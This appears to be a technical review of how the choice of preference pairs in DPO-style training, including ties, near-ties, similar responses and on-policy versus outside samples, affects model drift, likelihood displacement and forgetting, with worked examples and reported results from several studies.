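The margins on held-out translation pairs suggest that much of the movement avoided by including ties was useless. At β = 0.1, the average margin on clear pairs was 8.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 2.4 after training with ties included. These margins correspond to log-probability shifts of 82 and 24 nats.

On held-out ties, the average margin was close to zero whether or not the training data included ties, but the standard deviation was 13.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 4.8 when ties were included. The model trained only on clear pairs had therefore learned strong preferences between equally good translations, typically shifting their log-ratio by something like 130 nats in one direction or the other.

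The ties can hold the policy back like this only if their labels are close to random. Chen and colleagues checked this for the summaries by reversing the label on every tie. The win rate at β = 0.3 went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within the noise, so those labels carried little information. During translation training at β = 0.7, the margins on ties hardly grew. Their gradient weights therefore stayed high, and the margins on the clear pairs grew less than they did without ties.

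### A worked example with coin-flips

Suppose a dataset repeatedly compares two types of response, and the better type wins 95% of the time. The target shift at β = 0.1 is log(0.95/0.05)/0.1, or 29.4 nats. If the better type instead wins 50% of the time in half of the comparisons and still wins 95% in the rest, its overall win rate drops to 72.5% and the target shift falls to 9.7 nats.

| Share of coin-flips | Win rate of the better type | Target shift at β = 0.1 | Highest possible target |
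|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 29.4 nats | no limit |
| one eighth | 89.4% | 21.3 nats | 27.1 nats |
| half | 72.5% | 9.7 nats | 11.0 nats |

The last column is the target if the better type wins every comparison that isn't a coin-flip. If half the comparisons are coin-flips, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, so the target cannot exceed log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. Even a small share of coin-flips makes the target finite.

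The example assumes that the model cannot tell ties from clear pairs. If it can, the margins on ties stay near zero and those on clear pairs are unaffected. Half the pairs in Chen and colleagues' translation runs were ties, so a model that could not distinguish them at all would end with an average margin of at most 1.10 on clear pairs. The measured averages were 2.4, 2.3 and 2.5 at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The model had partly learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart, but the ties still restrained it.

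The labels on tied pairs must also be random. Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-only pairs showed that labels can consistently favor one style even when the content is equal. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, once with highly rated responses and once with poorly rated ones. The Llama-3-8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from about 10% to 6.3% and 7.6%, with a standard error of about one point. A Mistral model gained about a point. If the labels had been random, neither model should have moved much. The labels on the Llama pairs probably favored some feature consistently, perhaps length. Before using ties to keep a model near its starting point, a developer should check that the chosen responses are not systematically longer, more formal or more heavily formatted than the rejected ones.

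### Losses that recognise a tie

Plain DPO treats a tie as a win with an unreliable label. Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with two existing models of choice in which a tie is a third outcome.

Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α, and declare a tie when the difference they sense falls below it. In terms of the implicit reward margin m,

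P(chosen wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (exp(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both models have a parameter for how common ties are, and Chen and colleagues set it so that two equally good responses tie half the time. For Rao–Kupper this means α = log 3. Davidson's formulas then simplify to

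P(chosen wins) = σ(m/2)²

P(tie) = 2 · σ(m/2) · σ(−m/2)

This is what would happen if two independent judges each compared the responses at half the margin, and a win required them to agree.

The training loss is the negative log-probability of whichever outcome the dataset records. The next table gives the weight on each pair's gradient, omitting the constant β. A positive weight widens the margin, and a negative weight narrows it.

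| Pair | Plain DPO | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, m = 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Clear pair, m = 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Tie, m = 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, m = 2 | 0.12 | −0.67 | −0.23 |

Under the tie-aware losses, a tied pair has no effect at the start of training. If a margin develops between its two responses, the loss pulls that margin back towards zero, whichever response is labelled as preferred. Clear pairs keep widening their margins for longer than they do under plain DPO.

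This was a large improvement for the summaries. With the Rao–Kupper loss at β = 0.5, the policy won 65.6% of comparisons at a KL of 6.2 nats. Plain DPO on clear pairs won 59.0% at about the same KL and needed 38 nats to reach 66.4%. In Chinese–English translation, Rao–Kupper matched the best ordinary score of 67.1 at 11.7 nats. Plain DPO on clear pairs needed at least 29 nats to reach that score.

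French–English shows no such gain. Rao–Kupper and plain DPO on clear pairs both scored 76.5 at about 11 nats, and the Rao–Kupper translations were 20% longer than the human ones. The Davidson loss at β = 0.5 reached 51.9 nats and produced translations more than four times too long. This is the weakest of the three tests because it has only about 800 source sentences, but it shows that a tie-aware loss doesn't guarantee a stable model.

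Changing the loss without changing β can also increase drift. For the summaries at β = 0.1, KL was 26.8 nats for plain DPO on clear pairs, 17.2 with ties added, 40.5 for Rao–Kupper and 54.1 for Davidson. The coin-flip example illustrates one reason. If half of the comparisons are ties and the better type wins 95% of the rest, plain DPO with random labels on the ties has a target of 9.7 nats at β = 0.1, while the Rao–Kupper loss is minimized at 11.5 nats and the Davidson loss at 19.4. The tie-aware losses gave a better score for the drift they caused, but a developer who wants less drift has to raise β when using them.

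### Training on the easiest pairs

Gao and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite mix. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by validation loss and trains only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easiest to hardest. They started with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had been through SFT but no preference training, and set β to 0.01. Compared with plain DPO, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's length-adjusted gain was smaller, from 18.2% to 24.9%, and they acknowledge that the method favours long responses.

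They tested several explanations for the harm that hard pairs do. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so mislabelling is not the main cause. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing randomly drawn pairs into every batch helped. Larger models could use more of the data. With Qwen-2.5 models on a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% at 3 billion parameters and 81% at 14 billion. They conclude that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn.

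Gao and colleagues did not measure KL, but there is reason to expect their selection to cause more drift per pair. Selecting by validation loss favours pairs that agree with the rest of the dataset, so dropping the hard pairs removes labels that would counteract the majority's effect on the model. Selective DPO also produced larger margins on test pairs than plain DPO. At β = 0.01, even the margin of 0.4 above which they count a pair as learned corresponds to a very large shift of 40 nats, though a margin alone does not determine KL.

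Mistral-7B's results on school mathematics (GSM8K) point the same way. It scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the last score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues give two causes for the drop. The selection removed many mathematics questions because they tend to count as hard, and the model carried its conversational style over to the test, where it often gave the right answer in the wrong format. The other three models lost at most 6 points relative to plain DPO.

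### Keeping near-ties for a different purpose

For a cleaner comparison of gap sizes, Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and ran DPO on Llama-3-8B with each set. Larger gaps led to higher win rates, a faster drop in loss and wider margins. Because each run used the same number of pairs, the wider margins mean that easy pairs separated chosen from rejected responses further. This agrees with the theory, but without a KL measurement it doesn't show how far the whole policy moved.

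They then argue against discarding near-ties. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs, then SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps. For Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4% with plain DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO, and the raw rate rose from 16.8% to 36.7%. (They used a different judge model from Gao and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.) On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The amount of SFT was critical. When they raised the threshold so that half the dataset went to SFT, the raw AlpacaEval rate dropped to 2.6%.

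MixDPO also seems to have preserved mathematical ability in one model. Mistral-7B scored 38.5% on GSM8K before training, 30.5% after plain DPO and 38.5% after MixDPO. This is not evidence that MixDPO drifts less, because SFT pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, most of which other models wrote, and this can move it away from the reference as easily as back towards it. A near-tie used for SFT also stops acting as an anchor, since there is no rejected response to balance the chosen one.

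### Training on the smallest implicit gaps

Qi and colleagues keep only the tenth of the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. They tested this on four datasets, with Tulu3-Llama3.1-8B-SFT as the starting point. On Skywork, the selected tenth gave a length-adjusted win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset and 19.6% for a random tenth. On UltraFeedback, the selected tenth and the full dataset both gave 18.4%, and a random tenth gave 17.5%. Across the four datasets, the selection had a modest effect, adding 0.9 to 1.3 points over a random tenth.

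They argue that a pair's gradient weight is larger when its margin is smaller, so a model learns more from small-gap pairs. But the gaps are measured with the selecting model, and the model about to be trained starts with the same weight on every pair. The gap is also signed, so the pairs ranked first are those where the selecting model disagrees most with the label. If it disagrees on a tenth of the dataset or more, the selection contains no pairs where it narrowly agrees. The selection could consist largely of mislabelled pairs, or of unusual preferences that the selecting model had failed to learn. So the study does not test near-ties, although it describes its pairs as having small gaps.

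It is also weak evidence about drift, because Qi and colleagues measured neither KL nor the trained policy's margins. Training on a tenth of the pairs takes about a tenth of the steps, which alone would normally limit how far the policy moves, whichever pairs are used.

### The gap or the quality of the chosen response

Pairs with a wide quality gap usually also have a higher-quality chosen response, since a common way to widen the gap is to take the best of many samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tries to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality. Changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect on performance when the chosen ones were fixed. Better quality in the chosen responses consistently helped when the rejected ones were fixed, and it also helped when the gap was held constant. The paper attributes the success of wide-gap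 pairs to their tendency to contain higher-quality chosen responses.

The reweighting formula reconciles this with the equal-rating experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which the quality of the pairs made little difference. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the policy stays at the reference however good the responses are, so quality can affect the policy only when the two distributions differ.

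The formula also implies that if the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the policy at the minimum equals the distribution of the chosen responses. Its drift then depends on how much those responses differ from the reference model's, not on their ratings. At lower β, the policy moves past the chosen distribution. If the reference uses style A half the time and the chosen responses use it 60% of the time, the policy at the minimum uses it 60% of the time with β = 1 (a reverse KL of 0.02 nats) and 98% of the time with β = 0.1 (0.61 nats).

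The rejected side may also matter more for preservation than for scores. Suppose a kind of response makes up 1% of the chosen side. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies its weight by e⁻²³ if it makes up 10% of the rejected side, and by e⁻³⁴ if it makes up 30%. The policy has stopped producing it in either case, so chat benchmark scores and the reverse KL would be almost the same in both, but the forward KL would differ. Performance benchmarks like those in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* therefore can't rule out this kind of loss.

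### Why the recommendations conflict

The conflict is partly about what "difficult" means. For Gao and colleagues, a difficult pair is one that is hard to predict from the rest of the dataset. For Pang and colleagues, it is one whose responses have close ratings, and for Qi and colleagues, it is one on which an already trained model has a small or negative margin. The 15-digit sum could be difficult in the first sense and easy in the second. Advice to drop difficult pairs and advice to keep them can therefore both be right, because they can refer to different pairs.

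The starting model matters too. Gao and colleagues began with models that had never had preference training and won only about 5% of comparisons. Such models can improve a lot by moving quickly towards the style that judges like, and consistent, easy pairs move them that way. Pang and colleagues tried Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, and got a length-adjusted win rate of 3.3%, against 19.5% for plain DPO. Their implementation may have been at fault, but a strong push in one direction can also do more harm to a model that is already good.

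The studies differ most in how they measure success. A chat benchmark rewards useful movement and doesn't penalize the rest. By that standard a near-tie is a wasted training example, because it adds little to the win rate and slows learning from the pairs that do. Chen and colleagues, who also measured how far the model moved, found that the same slowing kept a translation model from collapsing. A developer whose model already behaves well should therefore be wary of selection rules tuned on win rates. Discarding near-ties makes sense when the aim is to change a model as much as the data allow, but it also removes the pairs that teach the model where not to change.

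## Screening out pairs whose two responses are too alike

Pairs whose responses are close in quality (near-ties) can keep a policy near its reference model. Closeness in wording, or in the internal vectors that a model computes as it reads the responses, affects drift differently. If the model represents both responses in nearly the same way, it can't easily make one less likely without doing the same to the other. Training can then lower the probability of both and shift it to other responses.

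A pair can have either kind of closeness without the other:

| | Model represents them alike | Model represents them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Two polite refusals of the same request | A good haiku and a good limerick |
| Unequal quality | A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign | A correct answer and an off-topic one |

Rating gaps are a poor guide to similarity. Pang and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure the distance between the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair, and found that the responses tended to be closer together in pairs with wider rating gaps. They attribute this to the embedding model. A language model can also treat responses as similar when a reader would not. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses,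 however different their meaning.

### Why both probabilities can fall

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. This can happen under the DPO loss, and examining a single training step shows why.

Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g_r be the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. Up to a common positive factor, the results are

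change in log π(c) = |g_c|² − g_c·g_r

change in log π(r) = g_c·g_r − |g_r|²

The gap grows by |g_c − g_r|², which is never negative, but the chosen response still loses probability whenever g_c·g_r is larger than |g_c|². Suppose the two gradients point the same way and have lengths 2 and 3. The chosen response then changes by 4 − 6 = −2 and the rejected one by 6 − 9 = −3, so the gap widens by 1 even though both responses become less likely. With the labels swapped, both would become more likely. If the gradients were at right angles, the chosen response would rise by 4 and the rejected one would fall by 9.

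Similarity alone is therefore not enough to lower the chosen response. The rejected response's gradient must also be the longer of the two.

### Where the lost probability goes

The simplest case is a response of one token. The model turns the prompt into a vector, the *hidden embedding*, and has another vector, the *unembedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in a similar direction.

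In a made-up example, each unembedding has two coordinates, for negativity and plainness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points away from negativity because "Never" is the more negative word. Moving the hidden embedding half that distance leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2.5 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at 53%, 0.3% and 46%. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" much more strongly, and nearly half the time it says "Yes". (A real update also changes the unembeddings, which raises "No" directly and works against the fall.)

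Razin and colleagues saw this happen in three real models. In each run, they trained a model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and used one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
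|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other spellings of "no", and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

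They call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Much of the displacement here was benign, since the probability went to the chosen word in lower case or with a space in front. The catastrophic displacement came early in training. After 5 steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average, but by step 25 spellings of "no" had taken its place. Real training runs usually use each pair only a few times, so they may stop in this early phase.

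The effect also occurred under IPO, even though its loss has a finite target for each pair. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" and "Sure" were among the tokens that gained probability.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how strongly a pair will push its own chosen response down. They call it the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

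CHES = H_c·H_r − |H_c|²

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes before each token of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. The formula is the earlier expression for the change in log π(c) with its sign reversed and the embeddings in place of the gradients. The first term measures how much the two responses overlap, and so how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The second measures the chosen response's overlap with itself, which helps training raise that response's probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in log π(c).

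The exact derivation multiplies every product of embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive, and they set them all to one. With this simplification, the score takes little compute, since it needs one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test this, they ranked the pairs by CHES score in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, a smaller set with human preferences. They took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by CHES matched their order by displacement exactly in every model. The chosen responses became more likely after training on low-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on high-scoring ones. Rankings by edit distance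 (how many changes turn one response into the other) did not predict displacement, and neither did rankings by the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings. For almost all of the subsets selected with those two measures, the chosen responses became more likely.

CHES also depends on response length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so the sum of a longer response's embeddings is larger, and high-scoring pairs often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues didn't compare CHES with a score based only on the difference in length, so some of its success may come from length. They also define a *length-normalised* version, which uses the average embedding of each response instead of the sum.

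### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the most worrying result, training meant to make models safer made them refuse fewer harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on these prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

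The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training made one refusal in each of these pairs less likely, which also made other refusals less likely and compliant responses more likely. Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two compliant responses, and this caused a similar drop in refusals.

Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results to choosing it with a reward model, so random labels on near-ties failed to keep these models near their starting point. Random labels cancel on average in the one-step formulas above, so the damage probably built up over several large steps. The learning rate was 50 times the one in the CHES tests. Anyone using near-ties to keep a model near its starting point should check that the learning rate is low enough.

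Razin and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding an SFT term to the loss, to reward the model for making the chosen response more likely, prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Most of the removed pairs had two responses of the same type.

The filter kept only 5% of the data, about 18 pairs, which is less than one training batch. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but above that the refusal rate dropped again. The main comparison has no random subset of the same size, so part of the benefit could come from training less, though that doesn't explain why refusals rose above their starting rate. The experiment also can't separate the two kinds of closeness, because two refusals have similar representations and are also equal on the judge's criterion. A developer could probably get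 much of the benefit without CHES by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one compliant response.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's explanation depends instead on how unlikely the rejected response is. When training pushes a token down, the softmax raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain the most. If the rejected token was very unlikely, it has almost no probability to lose, so most of what the likeliest token gains comes from the other tokens.

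The table applies one large step of this kind to five tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down E | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 77.5% | 31.4% |
| B | 25% | 16.0% | 48.1% |
| C | 10% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| D | 4% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| E | 1% | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of E, which was only 1%, raised A's probability by more than 17 percentage points. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on A the *squeezing effect*. Lowering A's probability instead raised the probabilities of all the others.

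The experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs. During training, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. But the summed log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. Much of the lost probability had therefore gone to tokens that were already the most likely, which can make the model repeat phrases.

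To address this, they run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%. The drawback for keeping a model close to its starting point is that the extra SFT itself moves the model towards responses that other models or people wrote.

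Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing fully explains displacement. They prove that if the responses are single tokens and the hidden embeddings stay fixed, the chosen response never loses probability, because the push on the chosen token offsets the squeeze. The offset is exact only because both tokens follow the same text. Once two longer responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so the rejected response's tokens can be squeezed without an offset. Both accounts may therefore be right, with overlap between embeddings mattering most for similar responses and squeezing for unlikely ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats overlap and squeezing as a single effect.

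Removing similar pairs can leave a dataset of very dissimilar ones whose rejected responses the model would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that in models handling both images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is this kind of "easy negative". A developer who screens by CHES should also check how likely the rejected responses are under the reference model.

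### Propping up the chosen response

Before CHES, Pal and colleagues argued in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, and showed it in controlled settings. Such pairs share most of their tokens, so the upward and downward pushes on most tokens nearly cancel. Later tests by Razin and colleagues suggest that edit distance predicts displacement poorly on ordinary chat data, where few pairs differ by only a word or two.

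Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, changes the loss instead of the data:

loss = −log σ(m − βλ · max(0, log[ref(c)/π(c)]))

Here m is the usual implicit reward margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which reduces the margin only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference. Suppose β is 0.1, λ is 5, and training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 nats and that of the rejected one by 40. Plain DPO has a margin of 3 and gives the pair little weight. Under DPOP the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, so the pair has a large weight again, and the push on the chosen response is six times as strong as the push on the rejected one.

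An SFT term keeps raising the chosen response's probability, even when it is already higher than under the reference model. DPOP stops at the reference probability, which seems better suited to preserving the reference model's behavior. But a response of a few hundred tokens may have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so keeping that probability from falling directly constrains almost none of the model's distribution. Any wider protection has to come through the parameters that responses share.

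Pang and colleagues compared these remedies on Llama-3-8B, using UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Plain DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
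| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |

All the remedies scored below plain DPO. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned these remedies less carefully than their own. They also didn't report KL or the chosen responses' log-probabilities, so the remedies may have reduced displacement and still lowered the win rate. DPOP did change the model, since its raw win rate ended well below the starting point. The results fit a suggestion by Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign in general chat training, where many different responses are acceptable. If so, screening would discard data while preventing little harm.

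### Running a screen

A developer who wants to screen a dataset could proceed as follows:

1. Run the reference model over every pair and compute the length-normalised CHES score. The scores depend on the model, so a new starting model needs new ones.
2. Rank the pairs and read some from both ends. If the top of the list consists of one recognisable type, such as double refusals, a simple rule may be enough.
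3. Remove the highest-scoring pairs, trying several cut-offs. The refusal experiment required removing at least 85% of the data, while on chat data even a 10% cut brought no gain.
4. Train again from the reference model. For comparison, train on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps.
5. Compare the chosen responses' log-probabilities before and after training, on held-out pairs as well as the training pairs. Then sample from the model to see which responses have gained.

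The held-out pairs matter because displacement also occurs outside the training data, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows. If the reference model wrote both responses in each held-out pair, the average fall in log-probability across all chosen and rejected responses also estimates the forward KL. A per-token breakdown is useful too, because a large fall for a whole response may come from only a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few such outliers.

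On eight H100 GPUs, Pang and colleagues needed 50 minutes to compute CHES scores for UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, longer than the roughly 40 minutes they needed to train on all of them. The largest model in either group's CHES tests has 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the score works on larger ones.

Heavy filtering can also remove what the model most needs to learn. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) filtered pairs by reward gap, which measures quality, not similarity. The selection method made almost no difference when 20% or 40% of pairs were dropped, but performance on two instruction-following benchmarks fell sharply when 90% were dropped.

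Minimal-edit pairs, such as a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign, isolate a single error better than any other kind of pair, but a similarity screen removes them early. If the two responses' average embeddings have about the same magnitude, the length-normalised score can't rise much above zero, and nearly identical responses come closest to that limit.

One alternative is to train on these pairs with a different loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) finds the point where a model's reasoning goes wrong, replaces the faulty passage, and trains the model to reproduce the correction. This loss does not directly lower the probability of the faulty passage, so it avoids the push that causes displacement, but the paper leaves a systematic comparison with DPO to future work.

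*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes ComPO, a method that keeps the comparison between the two responses. ComPO sets aside pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model and runs ordinary preference training on the rest. For the pairs set aside, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, an outcome that DPO's loss does not guarantee. It then combines the results into an update. In experiments on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, ComPO improved length-adjusted win rates over existing methods, and the changes in likelihood on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

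## Choosing whose responses go into the pairs

Developers can take the responses in a preference pair from the model being trained, another model or a person. Training on responses sampled from the current model tends to keep it near its starting point, while training on text from another source can move it almost anywhere. Most measurements of forgetting come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, rather than from human preferences. Many of the conclusions drawn from them, but not all, also apply to preference pairs.

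### Why a model's own samples keep it close

When a model learns from its own samples, training directly raises the probability only of responses that the model already writes sometimes. Supervised fine-tuning on someone else's responses has no such limit, because its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the other author's distribution, however far that is from the model's starting point.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the first half of this precise with a lemma about rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from a model and keeping only the correct ones. Let p be the model's distribution and p(S) the total probability it gives to the set S of correct responses. The kept samples then follow p(y)/p(S). Of all distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to p in reverse KL. To prove it, take any distribution q that puts all its probability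 on correct responses. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ kept samples) − log p(S)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the distribution of the kept samples. The smallest possible drift is therefore −log p(S), which is 1.39 nats for a model that is already right a quarter of the time.

Suppose such a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time, and correct answer C once in a billion tries. The table shows three training targets with perfect accuracy.

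| Source of the training answers | A | B | C | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct samples | 80% | 20% | almost 0 | 1.39 |
| An author who always writes B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 3.00 |
| An author who always writes C | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20.7 |

Shenfeld and colleagues extend the lemma to a whole run of reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1. Each step moves the policy towards its own correct samples, and they prove that repeated steps lead to the always-correct policy nearest the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, and they acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't.

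A similar limit applies to preferences, even though they don't divide responses into correct and incorrect. If a developer samples two responses independently from the model and a judge picks one, a response's frequency among the chosen responses is twice its probability under the model times its average win rate. Since the win rate is at most 1, no response is more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in the model's output. The distribution of chosen responses is therefore within log 2, or 0.69 nats, of the model. DPO at a low β can still move the policy much further from the model than that.

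### Drift on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. Some runs used SFT, and the others used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For the language models, they used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Stronger models wrote the SFT answers for mathematics (DeepSeek-R1) and chemistry (GPT-4o), and the training data included only answers with the right final result.

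They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Lighter training teaches a model less but also makes it forget less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. Scores on the old tasks stayed almost level as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

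To find out what drives forgetting, they used a toy problem that they could run thousands of times. They trained a small network to label images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different labelings were correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", and another used two labels for each group. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting on the clothing images a quadratic curve could explain (R²).

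| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, as did the different SFT labellings. In the language models, forward KL on the new task gave an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. It makes sense that forward KL fit slightly better than reverse KL, since reverse KL gives little weight to outputs that a policy has stopped producing.

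Their most encouraging result for anyone choosing data is the oracle test. For each digit image, they computed which always-correct label distribution was closest to the starting network's and drew SFT labels from it. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. A fixed dataset can therefore preserve old skills as well as reinforcement learning can, if its answers have the right distribution. That distribution is easy to compute for ten possible labels but not for free text.

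### A preference method that drifted like SFT

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and makes bad responses less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods of training on the chemistry questions.

| | Only raises good responses | Also lowers bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
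| Fixed outside data | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. Here, its chosen responses were the SFT answers and its rejected responses were incorrect answers from an outside model. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and SimPO behaved like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, SFT and SimPO moved the model further in KL and caused more forgetting than the on-policy methods, so putting outside answers into preference pairs did not protect the model from forgetting.

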